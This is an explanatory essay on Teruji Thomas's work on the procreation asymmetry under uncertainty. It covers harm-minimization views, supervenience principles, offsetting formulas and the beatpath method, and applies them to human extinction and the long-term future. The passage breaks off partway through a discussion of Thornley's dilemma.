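# Teruji Thomas on the procreation asymmetry under uncertainty and what it implies for the long-term future

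## What the Asymmetry says and why uncertainty is a problem for it

Population ethics deals with choices that affect how many people will live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. One of its most debated ideas is that we ought not to create people who would have bad lives, while creating people who would have good lives is permissible but not required. Jan Narveson first discussed this view in 1967, and Jeff McMahan named it "the Asymmetry" in 1981. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) asks what the view requires of people who do not know how the lives they create will turn out, and applies his answer to human extinction.

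Thomas wrote the paper at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which issued it as a working paper in October 2019. A later version appeared in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. According to the institute's page for the paper, the working paper has additional material on cyclic choice, where verdicts on pairs of options form a cycle, and on "hard" forms of the Asymmetry, where creating good lives cannot justify harm to people who exist anyway. The institute asks readers to cite the journal article for everything else.

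### The two clauses and their motive

Thomas states the Asymmetry for a choice between only two options, creating no one and creating some additional people, where the choice doesn't affect anyone who exists either way. We ought not to create the new people if they would certainly have bad lives, and we may but need not create them if they would certainly have good lives. "Good" and "bad" refer to welfare over a whole life, with zero separating lives worth living from lives not worth living.

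Thomas explained the usual motive for the Asymmetry in a September 2019 talk. If we create someone who we know will have a bad life, that person is in some sense our victim and has a complaint about what we did. If we decline to create someone who would have had a good life, there is no victim to complain. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, similarly says that a miserable life harms the person who lives it, but failing to create a happy person harms nobody, since there is no such person.

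Timothy Sprigge objected that a happy child has as much reason to be grateful as a miserable child has to complain, so it is unclear why only the complaint should count. A defender can reply that gratitude does not imply a duty, since we also thank people for gifts they had no duty to give. Thomas sets out to build a complete theory around the Asymmetry, which many people are drawn to, without trying to settle this dispute.

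### What is at stake

The main rival is Expected Totalism, the view that we ought to maximize the expected sum of everyone's welfare. To calculate this, we multiply the total welfare in each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and add the results. Thomas compares a Good Future, containing 10^20 flourishing future lives, with an Extinct Future containing none. The figure is illustrative, but it is in line with estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

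Suppose a policy replaces a one-in-a-billion chance of the Extinct Future with a one-in-a-billion chance of the Good Future. In expectation it adds 10^20 × 10^−9 = 10^11 lives, or a hundred billion, compared with about eight billion people alive now. If future lives are roughly as good as present ones, then under Expected Totalism this shift in probability is worth more than ten times the welfare of everyone now alive, and would justify destroying all of that welfare to obtain it. In the talk, Thomas used a much smaller future of 10^16 people and a one-in-a-million chance, which gives ten billion expected lives, still more than the current population.

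Under the Asymmetry, by contrast, it is permissible to choose the Extinct Future over the Good Future in a straight choice. Thomas sets aside rights, special obligations, personal prerogatives and concern for equality, although one could also resist Expected Totalism by appealing to the rights of the present generation. He asks what we ought to do as far as impartial beneficence goes, and he mostly assumes that Expected Totalism is correct whenever the same people exist whatever we do, so the dispute is only about choices that change who exists.

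Even if extinction is permissible in Thomas's sense, there may still be decisive reasons to prevent it, for instance if humanity's survival matters independently of anyone's welfare. Thomas assigns a single probability to each possible state of the world and leaves out imprecise probabilities, where an agent holds a range of probability assignments at once. He grants that this is arguably an important omission when thinking about the long-run future.

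### Why expected value does not simply carry over

Both clauses of the Asymmetry contain the word "certainly", but no parent or government is ever certain how a life will go. Expected Totalism handles this uncertainty by assigning a number to every outcome and taking a probability-weighted average, but the Asymmetry does not provide suitable numbers for this.

Suppose Eve might never exist, exist with welfare 1, or exist with welfare 11. If the choice is between no Eve and Eve at 1, either option is permissible, and the same is true of no Eve and Eve at 11. If we score outcomes so that we ought to choose the higher score, and either option is permissible when the scores are equal, then Eve at 1 and Eve at 11 must both have the same score as no Eve, and therefore the same score as each other. But we clearly ought to choose Eve at 11 over Eve at 1. No set of scores gives all three verdicts,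 so we have no scores to average when we are uncertain which outcome an option will lead to.

Thomas also points out in the talk that standard expected utility theory assumes "ought to choose over" is transitive, meaning that if we ought to choose x over y and y over z, we ought to choose x over z. The Asymmetry strongly suggests that this relation is not transitive. A theory of the Asymmetry therefore needs its own account of risk, and in 2019 Thomas knew of no worked-out view that had a plausible one.

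### Minimizing harm

The best-known theory of the Asymmetry, the Harm Minimization View, starts from the idea of complaints. On this view, a person's harm under an option is how much better off she could have been under another available option, and we ought to choose the option with the least total harm to the people who exist under it.

Meacham defends a version of this view in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. He calls the highest welfare a person has under any available option her peak, and her harm is her peak minus the welfare she actually gets. In one of his examples, the agent can give two people 10 each, or give one of them 15 and the other 0. Their peaks are 15 and 10, for a total of 25. The even split does 25 − 20 = 5 units of harm and the uneven one does 25 − 15 = 10, so the agent ought to choose the even split. If the same people exist under every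 option, the sum of the peaks is fixed, so the option with the least harm is the one with the most total welfare. The view therefore differs from Expected Totalism only when some people may never exist.

Thomas's Case 1 has this feature:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eve | does not exist | −1 | 1 |

On this view, non-existence counts as zero when we work out Eve's peak. Suppose only Acts 1 and 2 are available. Eve has −1 under Act 2 but could have had zero by never existing, so Act 2 contains one unit of harm. Act 1 contains none, so we ought to choose it. Campbell calls this existential harm, as opposed to comparative harm, which is being worse off than one would have been in another life.

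Suppose the options are Acts 1 and 3. Under Act 3, Eve is at her peak of 1, so nobody suffers harm. Under Act 1, Eve misses out on a good life, but she does not exist, and the total covers only people who exist. Neither act harms anyone, so both are permissible, as the Asymmetry requires.

The zero thus counts only as an alternative that Eve could have had if she exists, and never as a low score for her if she doesn't. This is easy to arrange when outcomes are certain, because Eve either exists or doesn't, and Meacham assumes that the agent knows the definite outcome of every option. Under risk, Eve may exist in some states of the world and not in others, and it is no longer obvious whether to include her in the sum.

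### Three ways of adding risk

The most direct extension is to minimize expected harm, which is the sum of the total harm in each state weighted by that state's probability. In Thomas's counterexample, Case 4, we can either leave Eve uncreated or create her and let a coin toss determine her welfare. She gets 100 if the coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge, which has a tiny probability, say one in a million. Creating Eve then has an expected harm of one millionth of a unit, and leaving her uncreated has none, so the rule forbids creating her.

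Raising the 100 to 10,000 would not help, because a good life counts as zero harm however good it is, so it cannot offset the harm in the bad case. Since any child might have a bad life, the rule applied to ordinary procreation amounts to what Thomas calls a radical form of anti-natalism, the position that having children is wrong. Michael McDermott, an earlier proponent of harm minimization, suggested a variant that measures the harm in each state against the person's *expected* welfare under the alternatives. This changes nothing in Case 4, because Eve's expected welfare if we do not create her is zero, and on the edge she still falls one unit short of it.

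Perhaps the mistake is to tally harm state by state. We could instead average first, and say that an act harms a person when some alternative would have given her more expected welfare. Thomas reads Meacham's brief remarks on risk this way. In Case 4 the proposal works well, since creating Eve gives her an expected welfare of almost 100 and so does her no harm. But averaging requires a number for the states in which she does not exist, and the obvious number is zero. In Case 5 that leads to trouble:

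| | Adam, in every state | Eve, on heads or tails | Eve, on the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Act 2 | 10 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Act 3 | 15 | does not exist | 15 |

The Asymmetry permits either act in a choice between Acts 1 and 2. But if we count non-existence as zero welfare, Eve's expected welfare is 10 under Act 1 and 0 under Act 2, so Act 2 harms her by 10 units and we have to create her. Expected Totalism has the same implication, which contradicts the Asymmetry's clause on good lives.

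An obvious patch is to exempt anyone who is certain not to exist. Act 2 is then permissible again, but Act 3 may not be. Act 3 gives Eve some chance *p* of a life at 15, so her expected welfare is 15*p*, and choosing it over Act 1 harms her by 10 − 15*p*. For a tiny *p* this harm is almost 10 units, while Adam loses only 5 under Act 1, so the rule requires Act 1. If *p* were exactly zero, the exemption would apply and the rule would require Act 3 for Adam's sake. A one-in-a-million chance of an excellent life for Eve is therefore enough to make Act 3 impermissible, and it stays impermissible until *p* reaches one third. As Thomas says, it is hard to believe that we may choose Act 2 over Act 1 but not Act 3 over Act 1.

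Eve's expected welfare *conditional on existing*, which leaves states without her out of the average, cannot be the right measure of harm either, because it ignores how likely she is to exist. It does give a more sensible result in Case 5, where it is 10 under Act 1 and 15 under Act 3, and so favors Act 3. But in Case 6, where the probability that Eve exists matters most, it gives the wrong result. Act 1 creates her for certain, with welfare −10, while Act 2 creates her only if the coin lands on its edge, with welfare −11. Conditional on existing, she does better under Act 1, so the rule requires us to bring about a certain bad life to avoid a minute chance of a slightly worse one. Thomas thinks we ought to choose Act 2, and the clause on bad lives strongly suggests the same.

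### The Expectational Asymmetry

These cases do not prove that every harm-based treatment of risk must fail, and Thomas allows that other proposals may come readily to mind. He proposes that any acceptable theory should come close to satisfying a principle he calls the Expectational Asymmetry. As before, the choice is between creating no one and creating some additional people, with no effect on anyone else. The principle says that we ought not to create the new people if each would have a bad life in expectation, and that creating them is permissible but not required if each would have a good life in expectation.

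In Case 4, Eve's expected welfare is just under 100, so we may create her but don't have to. This matches how most people think about having children, who always run some risk of a bad life.

The principle is more permissive than it may seem. It allows us to create a person with equal chances of a life at 100 and a life at −99, because the expected value is +0.5. Anyone who finds that reckless will want to give the bad outcome more weight. Thomas mentions such risk-averse variants and leaves them open, claiming only that his version is "in the right ballpark".

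The principle also covers few choices. It applies only to choices between creating people and creating no one, which excludes Case 6 and the choice between Acts 1 and 3 in Case 5, where both options give Eve some chance of existing. It also doesn't apply when some of the new people can expect good lives and others bad ones, as in any realistic future for humanity. Thomas needs a general method for these choices, so he looks for principles that reduce any risky choice to one without risk, instead of repairing the definition of harm.

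## A few bad lives among many good ones: turning risky choices into certain ones

In Case 10, we can either create no one or create three people whose welfare is certain: Eve and Cain with 10 each, and Abel with −1. The Harm Minimization View requires us to create no one, because creating the three would cause Abel one unit of harm, while creating no one would harm nobody. Eve's and Cain's good lives don't change this, and neither would a thousand more like them.

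Any long future for humanity would contain some people like Abel, so the view favors extinction. Meacham recognizes the problem and briefly discusses considerations outside the view that might reverse this conclusion. Thomas is sympathetic to such considerations but doubts that they could outweigh the harm in potentially trillions of bad lives, which, on this view, the far more numerous good lives do not offset.

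One alternative is to let good lives offset bad ones, so that they can cancel the case against creating bad lives but never outweigh it. In his talk, Thomas borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain cannot require us to create the three, but they may justify doing so despite Abel's bad life.

Thomas therefore suggests the Group-Level Asymmetry, which applies when we can create some additional people or no one, and the choice affects no one else. We ought not to create the new people if their lives would certainly be bad on average, and we may create them but don't have to if their lives would certainly be good on average. In Case 10 the average is (10 + 10 − 1)/3, or about 6.3, so we may create the three people but don't have to.

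This closely resembles the Expectational Asymmetry, except that it averages over people instead of possible outcomes. Thomas argues that anyone who accepts one should accept the other. His argument uses three principles about when we must treat two choices the same way.

### Three principles for treating choices alike

Treating two choices in the same way means permitting the first option in one exactly when we permit the first option in the other, and likewise for the remaining options. Below, each cell of a table shows a person's welfare under both options. For example, "5 / 3" means that the person has welfare 5 if we choose the first option and 3 if we choose the second. A dash means that the person doesn't exist under that option.

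Personwise Supervenience applies when each person has the same probability of each such pair in both choices. Suppose we toss a fair coin and swap Adam's pairs between heads and tails:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, original choice | 5 / 3 | 0 / 4 |
| Adam, new choice | 0 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| Eve, both choices | 2 / 6 | 7 / 2 |

Adam still has a half chance of 5 / 3 and a half chance of 0 / 4, and nothing has changed for Eve, so we must treat the two choices alike. We have to swap each pair as a whole, because if we swapped only what Adam gets under the first option, he would face 0 / 3 and 5 / 4, and the principle would not apply.

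Statewise Supervenience applies when, in each state, the same number of people have each pair. It is a form of impartiality, since it matters how many people the choice affects in a given way but not who they are. Starting again from the original choice, we can swap Adam and Eve on heads and leave tails alone:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2 / 6 | 0 / 4 |
| Eve | 5 / 3 | 7 / 2 |

Scale Invariance lets us multiply the number of people, as long as the new people are exact copies of the old ones. In Thomas's example, Adam is the only person who might exist, and we then add Eve as his copy:

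| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 10 / 5 | 0 / — |
| Eve | 10 / 5 | 0 / — |

We must treat the choice that affects both of them in the same way as the choice that affects Adam alone.

### From a share of bad lives to a risk of one

In Case 11 we can create Ann, Bea and Cat or create no one. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the three people would have these welfare levels if we created them:

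| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Bea | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat | −1 | 10 | 10 |

We know that exactly one of the three people would have a bad life, but not which one. In every state, two people would be at 10 and one at −1, just as in Case 10, so Statewise Supervenience requires us to treat the two cases alike.

Ann, Bea and Cat each have a two-in-three chance of welfare 10 and a one-in-three chance of −1. Under Personwise Supervenience, we can rearrange Bea's and Cat's rows to match Ann's, so that all three have 10 in the first two states and −1 in the last. Scale Invariance then lets us drop Bea and Cat, since they are now copies of Ann. We are left with a choice about whether to create Ann alone, with a one-in-three chance of a bad life. Her expected welfare is (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × −1) = 19/3, the same as the average in Case 10.

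So anyone who accepts the principles and would permit this risk with Ann must also permit creating Eve, Cain and Abel. The same goes for smaller risks. In Case 4, Eve has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad life. The matching choice without risk is whether to create a million people, of whom 999,999 have 100 and one has −1. If we forbid creating the million, we must also forbid creating Eve.

A convinced anti-natalist could reverse the argument, starting from the judgment that we must not create Abel and concluding that we must not take the risk with Ann. Thomas argues in the other direction because he finds the Expectational Asymmetry more clearly plausible. But the link between the two principles can also make the Expectational Asymmetry look less plausible. The Expectational Asymmetry permits us to create someone with equal chances of 100 and −99, so the Group-Level Asymmetry must permit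 us to create a population in which half the people have 100 and the other half −99. Many people who would accept the gamble may object to creating that population. As Thomas notes, a risk-averse Expectational Asymmetry corresponds to an inequality-averse Group-Level Asymmetry, so we would have to modify both together.

### The Supervenience Theorem

The argument generalizes. According to the Supervenience Theorem, which Thomas proves in an appendix, anyone who accepts the three principles can work out what is permissible in every choice either from what is permissible when only one person might exist or from what is permissible when nothing is uncertain.

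The proof works the same way as the example. We start with the original choice affecting Adam and Eve and add a second coin toss, which splits heads and tails into two equally likely halves each without changing anyone's chances. In one half of heads and one half of tails, we swap Adam and Eve, as Statewise Supervenience allows. Each of them now has a one-in-four chance of each of the pairs 5 / 3, 0 / 4, 2 / 6 and 7 / 2. Personwise Supervenience lets us match Eve's pairs to Adam's in every state, and Scale Invariance lets us drop her as a copy, leaving one person with four equally likely pairs. If there are more than two people, we replace the second coin with a random reordering of all of them.

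To remove the risk as well, we turn probabilities into proportions of people. In the new case, there are four people, and each has one of the four pairs for certain. The same steps reduce this case to the same one-person choice, so we must treat it like the original. The first option gives the four people a total welfare of 14 and the second gives them 15, so someone who maximizes total welfare would choose the second.

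When the states are not equally likely, each state needs copies of each person in proportion to its probability. If heads has probability 2/3 and tails 1/3, we need two people with Adam's heads pair for every one with his tails pair, and the same for Eve. The appendix to the 2019 working paper omits this weighting. It takes the common denominator of the probabilities, here 3, and makes three copies of each person for every state, which would treat heads and tails as equally likely. The theorem still holds, because the proof works once we restore the weights. The corrected version also agrees with the general rule in the body of the paper, which depends only on the *expected* number of people with each combination of welfare levels, as a proportion of the people who might exist.

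Because copies come in whole numbers, this part of the proof covers only probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers. It also assumes finitely many people and states. Thomas thinks the restriction on probabilities is harmless, since it is hard to imagine two plausible theories that agree about all cases with such probabilities but disagree about other cases.

### Extending familiar theories to risk

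The theorem does not depend on the Asymmetry. It extends any theory of choices without risk that fits the principles to risky choices, in the only way the principles allow. Thomas gives two examples in the talk. If we maximize total welfare when we are certain of the outcomes, we must maximize expected total welfare when we are uncertain, a view called Expected Totalism. If we instead maximize average welfare when we are certain, then when we are uncertain we must maximize expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people.

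This ratio differs from expected average welfare. Suppose an act creates one person at 10 on heads and nine people at 0 on tails, and nobody else exists. The average is 10 or 0, so the expected average is 5. But the expected total and the expected number of people are both 5, so the ratio is 1. Thomas points out that the ratio is not the expected value of anything, so the principles can lead to violations of expected utility theory. Not relying on an expected value is useful for a theory of the Asymmetry, which has no set of scores to average.

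Thomas says that the only way to extend the Harm Minimization View to risky choices while keeping all three principles is to minimize expected total harm. That rule forbids creating Eve in Case 4. The proposal to average Eve's welfare before measuring harm permits creating her, so it violates at least one of the principles. Anyone who wants to permit creating her and keep all three principles has to change what the view implies when there is no risk, starting with Case 10.

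### Are the principles acceptable?

Egalitarians have a reason to reject Personwise Supervenience. Suppose we can either give Ann and Bob 5 each for certain, or take a gamble in which one gets 10 and the other gets 2, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. In a second choice, the gamble instead gives both of them 10 on heads and both 2 on tails. Each person has the same chances in both choices, so Personwise Supervenience requires us to treat the two choices alike. But the second gamble guarantees equality, and an egalitarian might permit only that one.

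In his doctoral thesis, *Topics in Population Ethics*, Thomas (2016) replies to a similar example from Roger Myerson. If the equal gamble is better than the unequal one, it should still be no worse after we take a tiny amount of welfare from both people in every outcome. But both would then have worse prospects than under the unequal gamble. Committed egalitarians may accept that implication, and Thomas leaves equality out of the later paper.

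Cibinel (2024) raises a problem in *Welfare and autonomy under risk* for any theory that evaluates outcomes by welfare alone, as Thomas's does. One policy gives two people welfare levels of 10 and 0, with a coin toss deciding who gets which, and another gives them 5 each. Both people prefer the first policy if they like taking risks and the second if they dislike it. The welfare levels and probabilities are the same either way, so a theory that considers only these must go against what both people want in at least one case. In the thesis, Thomas suggests that people may have different attitudes to risk because the facts about what is good for them leave the matter partly open. That explains how both attitudes can be reasonable, but not whether we should defer to them when choosing for other people.

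Scale Invariance conflicts with variable-value views, which behave like total utilitarianism in small populations and like average utilitarianism in large ones. On a version that Thomas takes from Yew-Kwang Ng, a population of *n* people with average welfare *w* has the value (1 − 0.9^*n*) × *w*. One person at 10 is worth 1, and two people at 9 are worth 1.71, so the larger population is better. But if we make both populations a thousand times larger, their values are almost exactly 10 and 9, so the smaller population is better. Thomas replies only that Scale Invariance is plausible as a principle about reasons of beneficence.

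A theorem in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) makes the disagreement less important in some cases. When the population unaffected by our choice is large enough compared with the affected one, variable-value views come to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, on which an extra life improves things only if its welfare is above a fixed level. That theory satisfies Scale Invariance. However, the unaffected population may not be large enough when the whole future of humanity is at stake.

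Statewise Supervenience is the most contested of the three. One objection, from Peter Diamond, is that tossing a coin to decide who gets the larger benefit is fairer than simply giving it to Ann, although one person gets it either way. Thomas sets fairness aside along with equality. But another objection bears directly on creating people:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Case 7: Eve | 1 / — | — / 10 |
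| Case 16: Ann | 1 / — | — / — |
| Case 16: Bea | — / — | — / 10 |

In Case 7, Eve has the same chance of existing under both options and would be better off under the second, so it seems that we ought to choose it for her sake. In Case 16, the second option takes away Ann's only chance of existing and gives Bea one, so the person who benefits is no longer the person who loses. But if we count someone in Case 7 who never exists, the same number of people in each state have each pair of outcomes under the two options, so Statewise Supervenience requires us to treat the cases alike.

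Thomas answers with an argument inspired by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Suppose Ann and Bea are Eve and Eve′, the person who never exists in Case 7, but we don't know which is which. If the coin lands heads, Ann is Eve and Bea is Eve′. If it lands tails, Ann is Eve′ and Bea is Eve. When we describe Case 7 using the names Ann and Bea, Ann has 1 / — on heads and Bea never exists. On tails, Ann never exists and Bea has — / 10. This is exactly the table for Case 16, although we have changed only the names. Cases 10 and 11 are related in the same way if we don't know which of Ann, Bea and Cat are Eve, Cain and Abel.

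Thomas calls this way of transforming cases "admittedly suspicious". A critic could say that one set of names is the right one, but would have to explain why. Insisting on proper names isn't enough, because both sets could be proper names and we might still not know which of them refer to the same person. Thomas agrees with Mahtani that there is no easy way to pick out a privileged set. This does not prove Statewise Supervenience, but anyone who rejects it needs a theory of choice under uncertainty that rules out the renaming without ruling out too much else.

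### Where the theorem comes from

The theorem generalizes a result by McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*. Their result builds on John Harsanyi's 1955 proof that if we assume expected utility theory, impartiality and respect for what is better for each person, we have to rank options by expected total utility. McCarthy and his co-authors drop expected utility theory and use weaker principles of impartiality and respect for individuals' prospects. They prove that one option is at least as good as another exactly when the average of everyone's prospects under the first would be at least as good for an individual as the average under the second. Their proof also works by averaging over every way of reordering the people.

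The later paper *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) also extends Harsanyi's theorem to populations of different sizes without assuming expected utility theory. It derives expectational total utilitarianism from dominance principles for states and for people, whereas Thomas's principles are compatible with other theories too.

McCarthy and colleagues rank options one by one, and their ranking is transitive. In the 2019 paper, Thomas instead asks when two whole choices are alike, and keeps track of what each person would get under every option at once. This allows intransitive verdicts, which the Asymmetry seems to require.

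In the thesis, Thomas had used principles like those of the joint paper to reduce population ethics to the question of how good a prospect is for a person who might not exist in it. He called this the "risky existential question". If non-existence has a definite value for her, the result is total utilitarianism or a critical-level version of it. If a prospect's value for her is just its value given that she exists, the result is a form of average utilitarianism. If we cannot compare two prospects that give her different chances of existing, we can compare options only when they have the same expected population size.

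None of these answers captures the Asymmetry. In 2016, Thomas suspected that neutrality about creating happy people required departing further from principles about what is better. The 2019 version doesn't require us to put a value on a chance of non-existence. It is enough to settle which options are permissible when only one person might exist, or when we know exactly who would exist and how well off they would be.

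## Costs to existing people and choices between different people: four theories

Thomas builds four theories of the Asymmetry for choices without risk. They differ on whether good new lives can justify making people who exist anyway worse off, and on whether we must create a happier person rather than a different, less happy one.

### Costs to people who exist anyway

In Case 12, Adam has 10 if we create no one. If we create Eve and Cain, all three have 9. Hard views forbid creating Eve and Cain, because Adam would lose one unit. Soft views permit it without requiring it. The Harm Minimization View is hard, since Adam's loss is the only harm in the case.

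Many philosophers find the hard verdict attractive. Suppose we could replace a small population of very happy people with a far larger one, in which the same people and many others have lives barely worth living. Most people think we ought to keep the small population, but a soft view permits the large one if it has enough people. In another example, from Melinda Roberts, we can either feed a starving child or create a happy one, and we ought to feed the starving child. Thomas finds intuitions about the first example murky and suspects that the second depends partly on the agent's power over the child, which he wants to leave aside.

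He also sees theoretical reasons to prefer a soft view. The Group-Level Asymmetry already allows good lives to justify creating some bad ones, and it is puzzling why they could not also justify harm to people who exist anyway. Case 13 adds support for a soft view. Eve is the only person who might exist, and we can suppose three equally likely states. Act 1 creates her with 10 in one state and does not create her in the other two, while Act 2 creates her with 9 in all three.

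Under the supervenience principles, we must treat this case like Case 12. Eve's one-in-three chance of having 10 rather than 9 corresponds to Adam, and her two-in-three chance of having 9 rather than not existing corresponds to Eve and Cain. So anyone who accepts the hard verdict in Case 12 must choose a one-in-three chance of existing at 10 over certain existence at 9. Reducing the chance to one in a million would not change this, because Eve would still be worse off under Act 2 in the only state where she exists either way. Roberts thinks that either act is permissible in Case 13. To hold this view and accept the hard verdict in Case 12, she would have to reject one of the principles.

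### Creating one person or another

In Case 8, we can create Eve with 1 or a different person, Eve′, with 10. Narrow views permit either, and wide views require us to create Eve′. Everyone agrees that if the choice were between creating Eve with 1 and creating her with 10, we ought to create her with 10. Derek Parfit's No Difference View treats the two choices alike, and many people accept it. But it is awkward to explain within the Asymmetry, because if a good life gives us no reason to create the person who would live it, it is unclear why we would have more reason to create one person than another.

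The principles tie Case 8 to Case 7, in which Act 1 creates Eve with welfare 1 if a coin lands heads and Act 2 creates her with welfare 10 if it lands tails. Choosing Act 1 seems gratuitous. Yet if we knew the coin had landed heads, we would be choosing between creating Eve with welfare 1 and creating no one, and either would be permissible. The same holds for tails, so it is hard to see why not knowing the result should make Act 1 wrong. Thomas suggests that Act 2 may be better, because it has more expected welfare, without being the act we ought to choose.

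David Boonin offers a counterexample to the wide verdict. Suppose Eve is a horse, and even a good horse life has fairly low welfare. It doesn't seem wrong to create her rather than a human with welfare 10, and it certainly seems less objectionable than giving her 1 when she could have had 10. A defender of the wide view can reply that the comparison applies only to suitable counterparts. Meacham's version of harm minimization already compares a person with a counterpart who may be someone else, and the counterpart relation might link two humans but not a human and a horse. Boonin's example therefore doesn't settle what to say about two possible children, and Thomas develops both kinds of view.

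### Offsetting and the four formulas

Thomas writes R(x/y) for the strength of the reasons for choosing x over y. It is positive if we ought to choose x, negative if we ought to choose y, and zero if either is permissible. He calculates it using a numerical rule for offsetting. If two numbers have the same sign, offsetting the first by the second leaves the first unchanged. If they have opposite signs, we add them but stop at zero. So −3 offset by 2 is −1, −3 offset by 10 is 0, and 3 offset by 10 is still 3.

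The narrow theories use three quantities. N is the total welfare of the necessary people under x minus their total under y. B is the same difference for contingent people with bad lives, and G is the same difference for contingent people with good lives.

- Narrow soft: R(x/y) = (N + B) offset by G
- Narrow hard: R(x/y) = N + (B offset by G)

The soft and hard views both let good new lives cancel the badness of new bad lives, but only the soft view lets them cancel harm to necessary people too. In Case 12, creating Eve and Cain gives N = −1 for necessary people, B = 0 for new bad lives and G = 18 for new good lives. On the soft view, the total is −1 offset by 18, which is 0, so we may create them. On the hard view, it is −1 + (0 offset by 18) = −1, so we ought not to.

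The wide theories compare contingent people as groups. Suppose x has at least as many people as y, and y has n contingent people. Thomas treats n of the contingent people in x like necessary people and calls the rest "excess" people. No particular person belongs to the excess, so he assigns every contingent person in x the average welfare of that group. If this average is a, and the average for the contingent people in y is b, then M is n(a − b) and E is a times the number of excess people.

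- Wide hard: R(x/y) = N + M, plus E if E is negative
- Wide soft: R(x/y) = N + M + E if E is negative, and (N + M) offset by E if E is positive

Suppose x creates three people with average welfare 6, y creates one different person with welfare 10, and nobody else is affected. Then M = 1 × (6 − 10) = −4 and E = 2 × 6 = 12. The wide hard view gives −4, so we ought to create the one happier person. The wide soft view and both narrow views give 0. In Case 8, M is 9 in favor of Eve′ and there is no excess, so both wide views require us to create her.

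The Supervenience Theorem extends the formulas to risk by replacing totals with expected totals. Eve can be a necessary person in one state and a contingent person in another. In Case 13, Act 2 has N = 1/3 × (9 − 10) = −1/3 and G = 2/3 × 9 = 6, so the narrow soft view gives 0 and the narrow hard view gives −1/3. For the wide theories, the average is the expected total welfare of contingent people divided by their expected number. In Case 7, the expected number of contingent people is one half for each act, so M is 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5 in favor of Act 2. Both narrow views give 0 in that case.

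The verdicts depend on how the formulas let good lives offset bad ones. In Case 18, we can create Eve with 5 and Cain with −1, or only Abel, with 5. Both narrow formulas compare the good lives first, so Eve and Abel cancel out, nothing offsets Cain's bad life and we ought to create Abel. If Eve's good life instead offset Cain's bad one directly, either option would be permissible. Thomas thinks the first verdict is more plausible but notes that the literature has not discussed the question. Giving good lives only half their weight in offsetting would rule out creating one person with 6 and another with −5, which the Group-Level Asymmetry permits.

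Thomas finds the narrow soft view the most natural of the four. Both soft views always permit the option with the greatest expected total welfare, so they are close to Expected Totalism and share some of its harshest implications. For example, they permit us to reduce Adam's welfare from 100 to −800 to create a thousand people with welfare 1 each, because the new people's total welfare of 1,000 fully offsets Adam's loss of 900.

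### Choosing among three or more options

The formulas compare two options at a time, so Thomas needs a rule for larger choices. He uses an example from Jacob Ross to show what the rule should achieve:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 10 | 20 | −200 |
| Eve | does not exist | 20 | 100 |

Act 2 is the Condorcet winner, meaning that we ought to choose it over any other act if those two were the only options. It is better than Act 1 for Adam and gives Eve a good life, and it has far more total welfare than Act 3. Yet the Harm Minimization View requires Act 1, because Adam misses out on only 10 units under Act 1, while Eve misses out on 80 under Act 2, since she could have had 100 under Act 3. Act 3, which we clearly shouldn't choose, thus makes the best option impermissible. Thomas requires any theory to imply that we ought to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there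 is one.

Sometimes there is none. Case 2 is a version of Parfit's mere addition paradox:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 100 | 105 | 95 |
| Eve | does not exist | 105 | 125 |
| Cain | does not exist | 105 | 125 |

The narrow hard view's verdicts on the three options form a cycle. We ought to choose Option 2 over Option 1 with strength 5, because Adam gains 5. We ought to choose Option 3 over Option 2 with strength 30, because the same three people have 345 in total instead of 315. And we ought to choose Option 1 over Option 3 with strength 5, because Adam gains 5 and the loss of Eve's and Cain's good lives doesn't count.

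The same problem arises in elections, where majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Thomas borrows a solution from voting theory, Markus Schulze's beatpath method, and replaces the size of a majority with the strength of reasons. We look for chains of options in which we ought to choose each option over the one before, and a chain is only as strong as its weakest step. One option beats another if the strongest chain leading to it from the other is stronger than any chain leading back. An option is permissible if no other option beats it. With finitely many options, at least one is always permissible, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only permissible option.

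In Case 2, the chain from Option 2 to Option 3 has strength 30, and the chain back, through Option 1, has strength 5. Option 3 therefore beats Option 2. The strongest chains between Options 1 and 3 have strength 5 in both directions, so neither option beats the other and the narrow hard view permits both. This result depends on the exact tie. If Adam had 94 under Option 3, the view would permit only Option 1, and if he had 96, it would permit only Option 3.

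The narrow soft view gives the same strengths for the first two comparisons. But between Options 1 and 3, the 250 units in Eve's and Cain's lives offset Adam's loss, and R is 0. A chain leads from Option 1 through Option 2 to Option 3, and none leads back, so only Option 3 is permissible. If Options 1 and 3 were the only options, the view would permit either.

Thomas Schwartz proposed a simpler rule that ignores strengths and would permit every option in a circle. Its drawback appears if we add to Case 2 an option that is just like Option 1 but worse for Adam, who exists alone with 99. On the narrow hard view, we ought to choose this new option over Option 3, so it joins the circle. Schwartz's rule therefore permits it, whereas beatpath rules it out.

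Campbell and Patrick Kaczmarek report in a 2024 paper that Thomas's journal article has only two theories, one narrow and one wide, and uses a simpler rule, which permits an option if there is no other option that we ought to choose over it. The article's narrow theory makes the same pairwise comparisons as the narrow soft view, and the simpler rule also permits only Option 3 in Case 2. Combined with a hard view, the simpler rule would permit no option in Case 2.

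### Thornley's dilemma

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, argues that narrow and wide views both run into trouble. Suppose we can create Amy with 1, create Bobby with 100, or create both of them with 10 each. If only the first two options were available, a narrow view would permit either. With all three, it faces a choice among unattractive verdicts:

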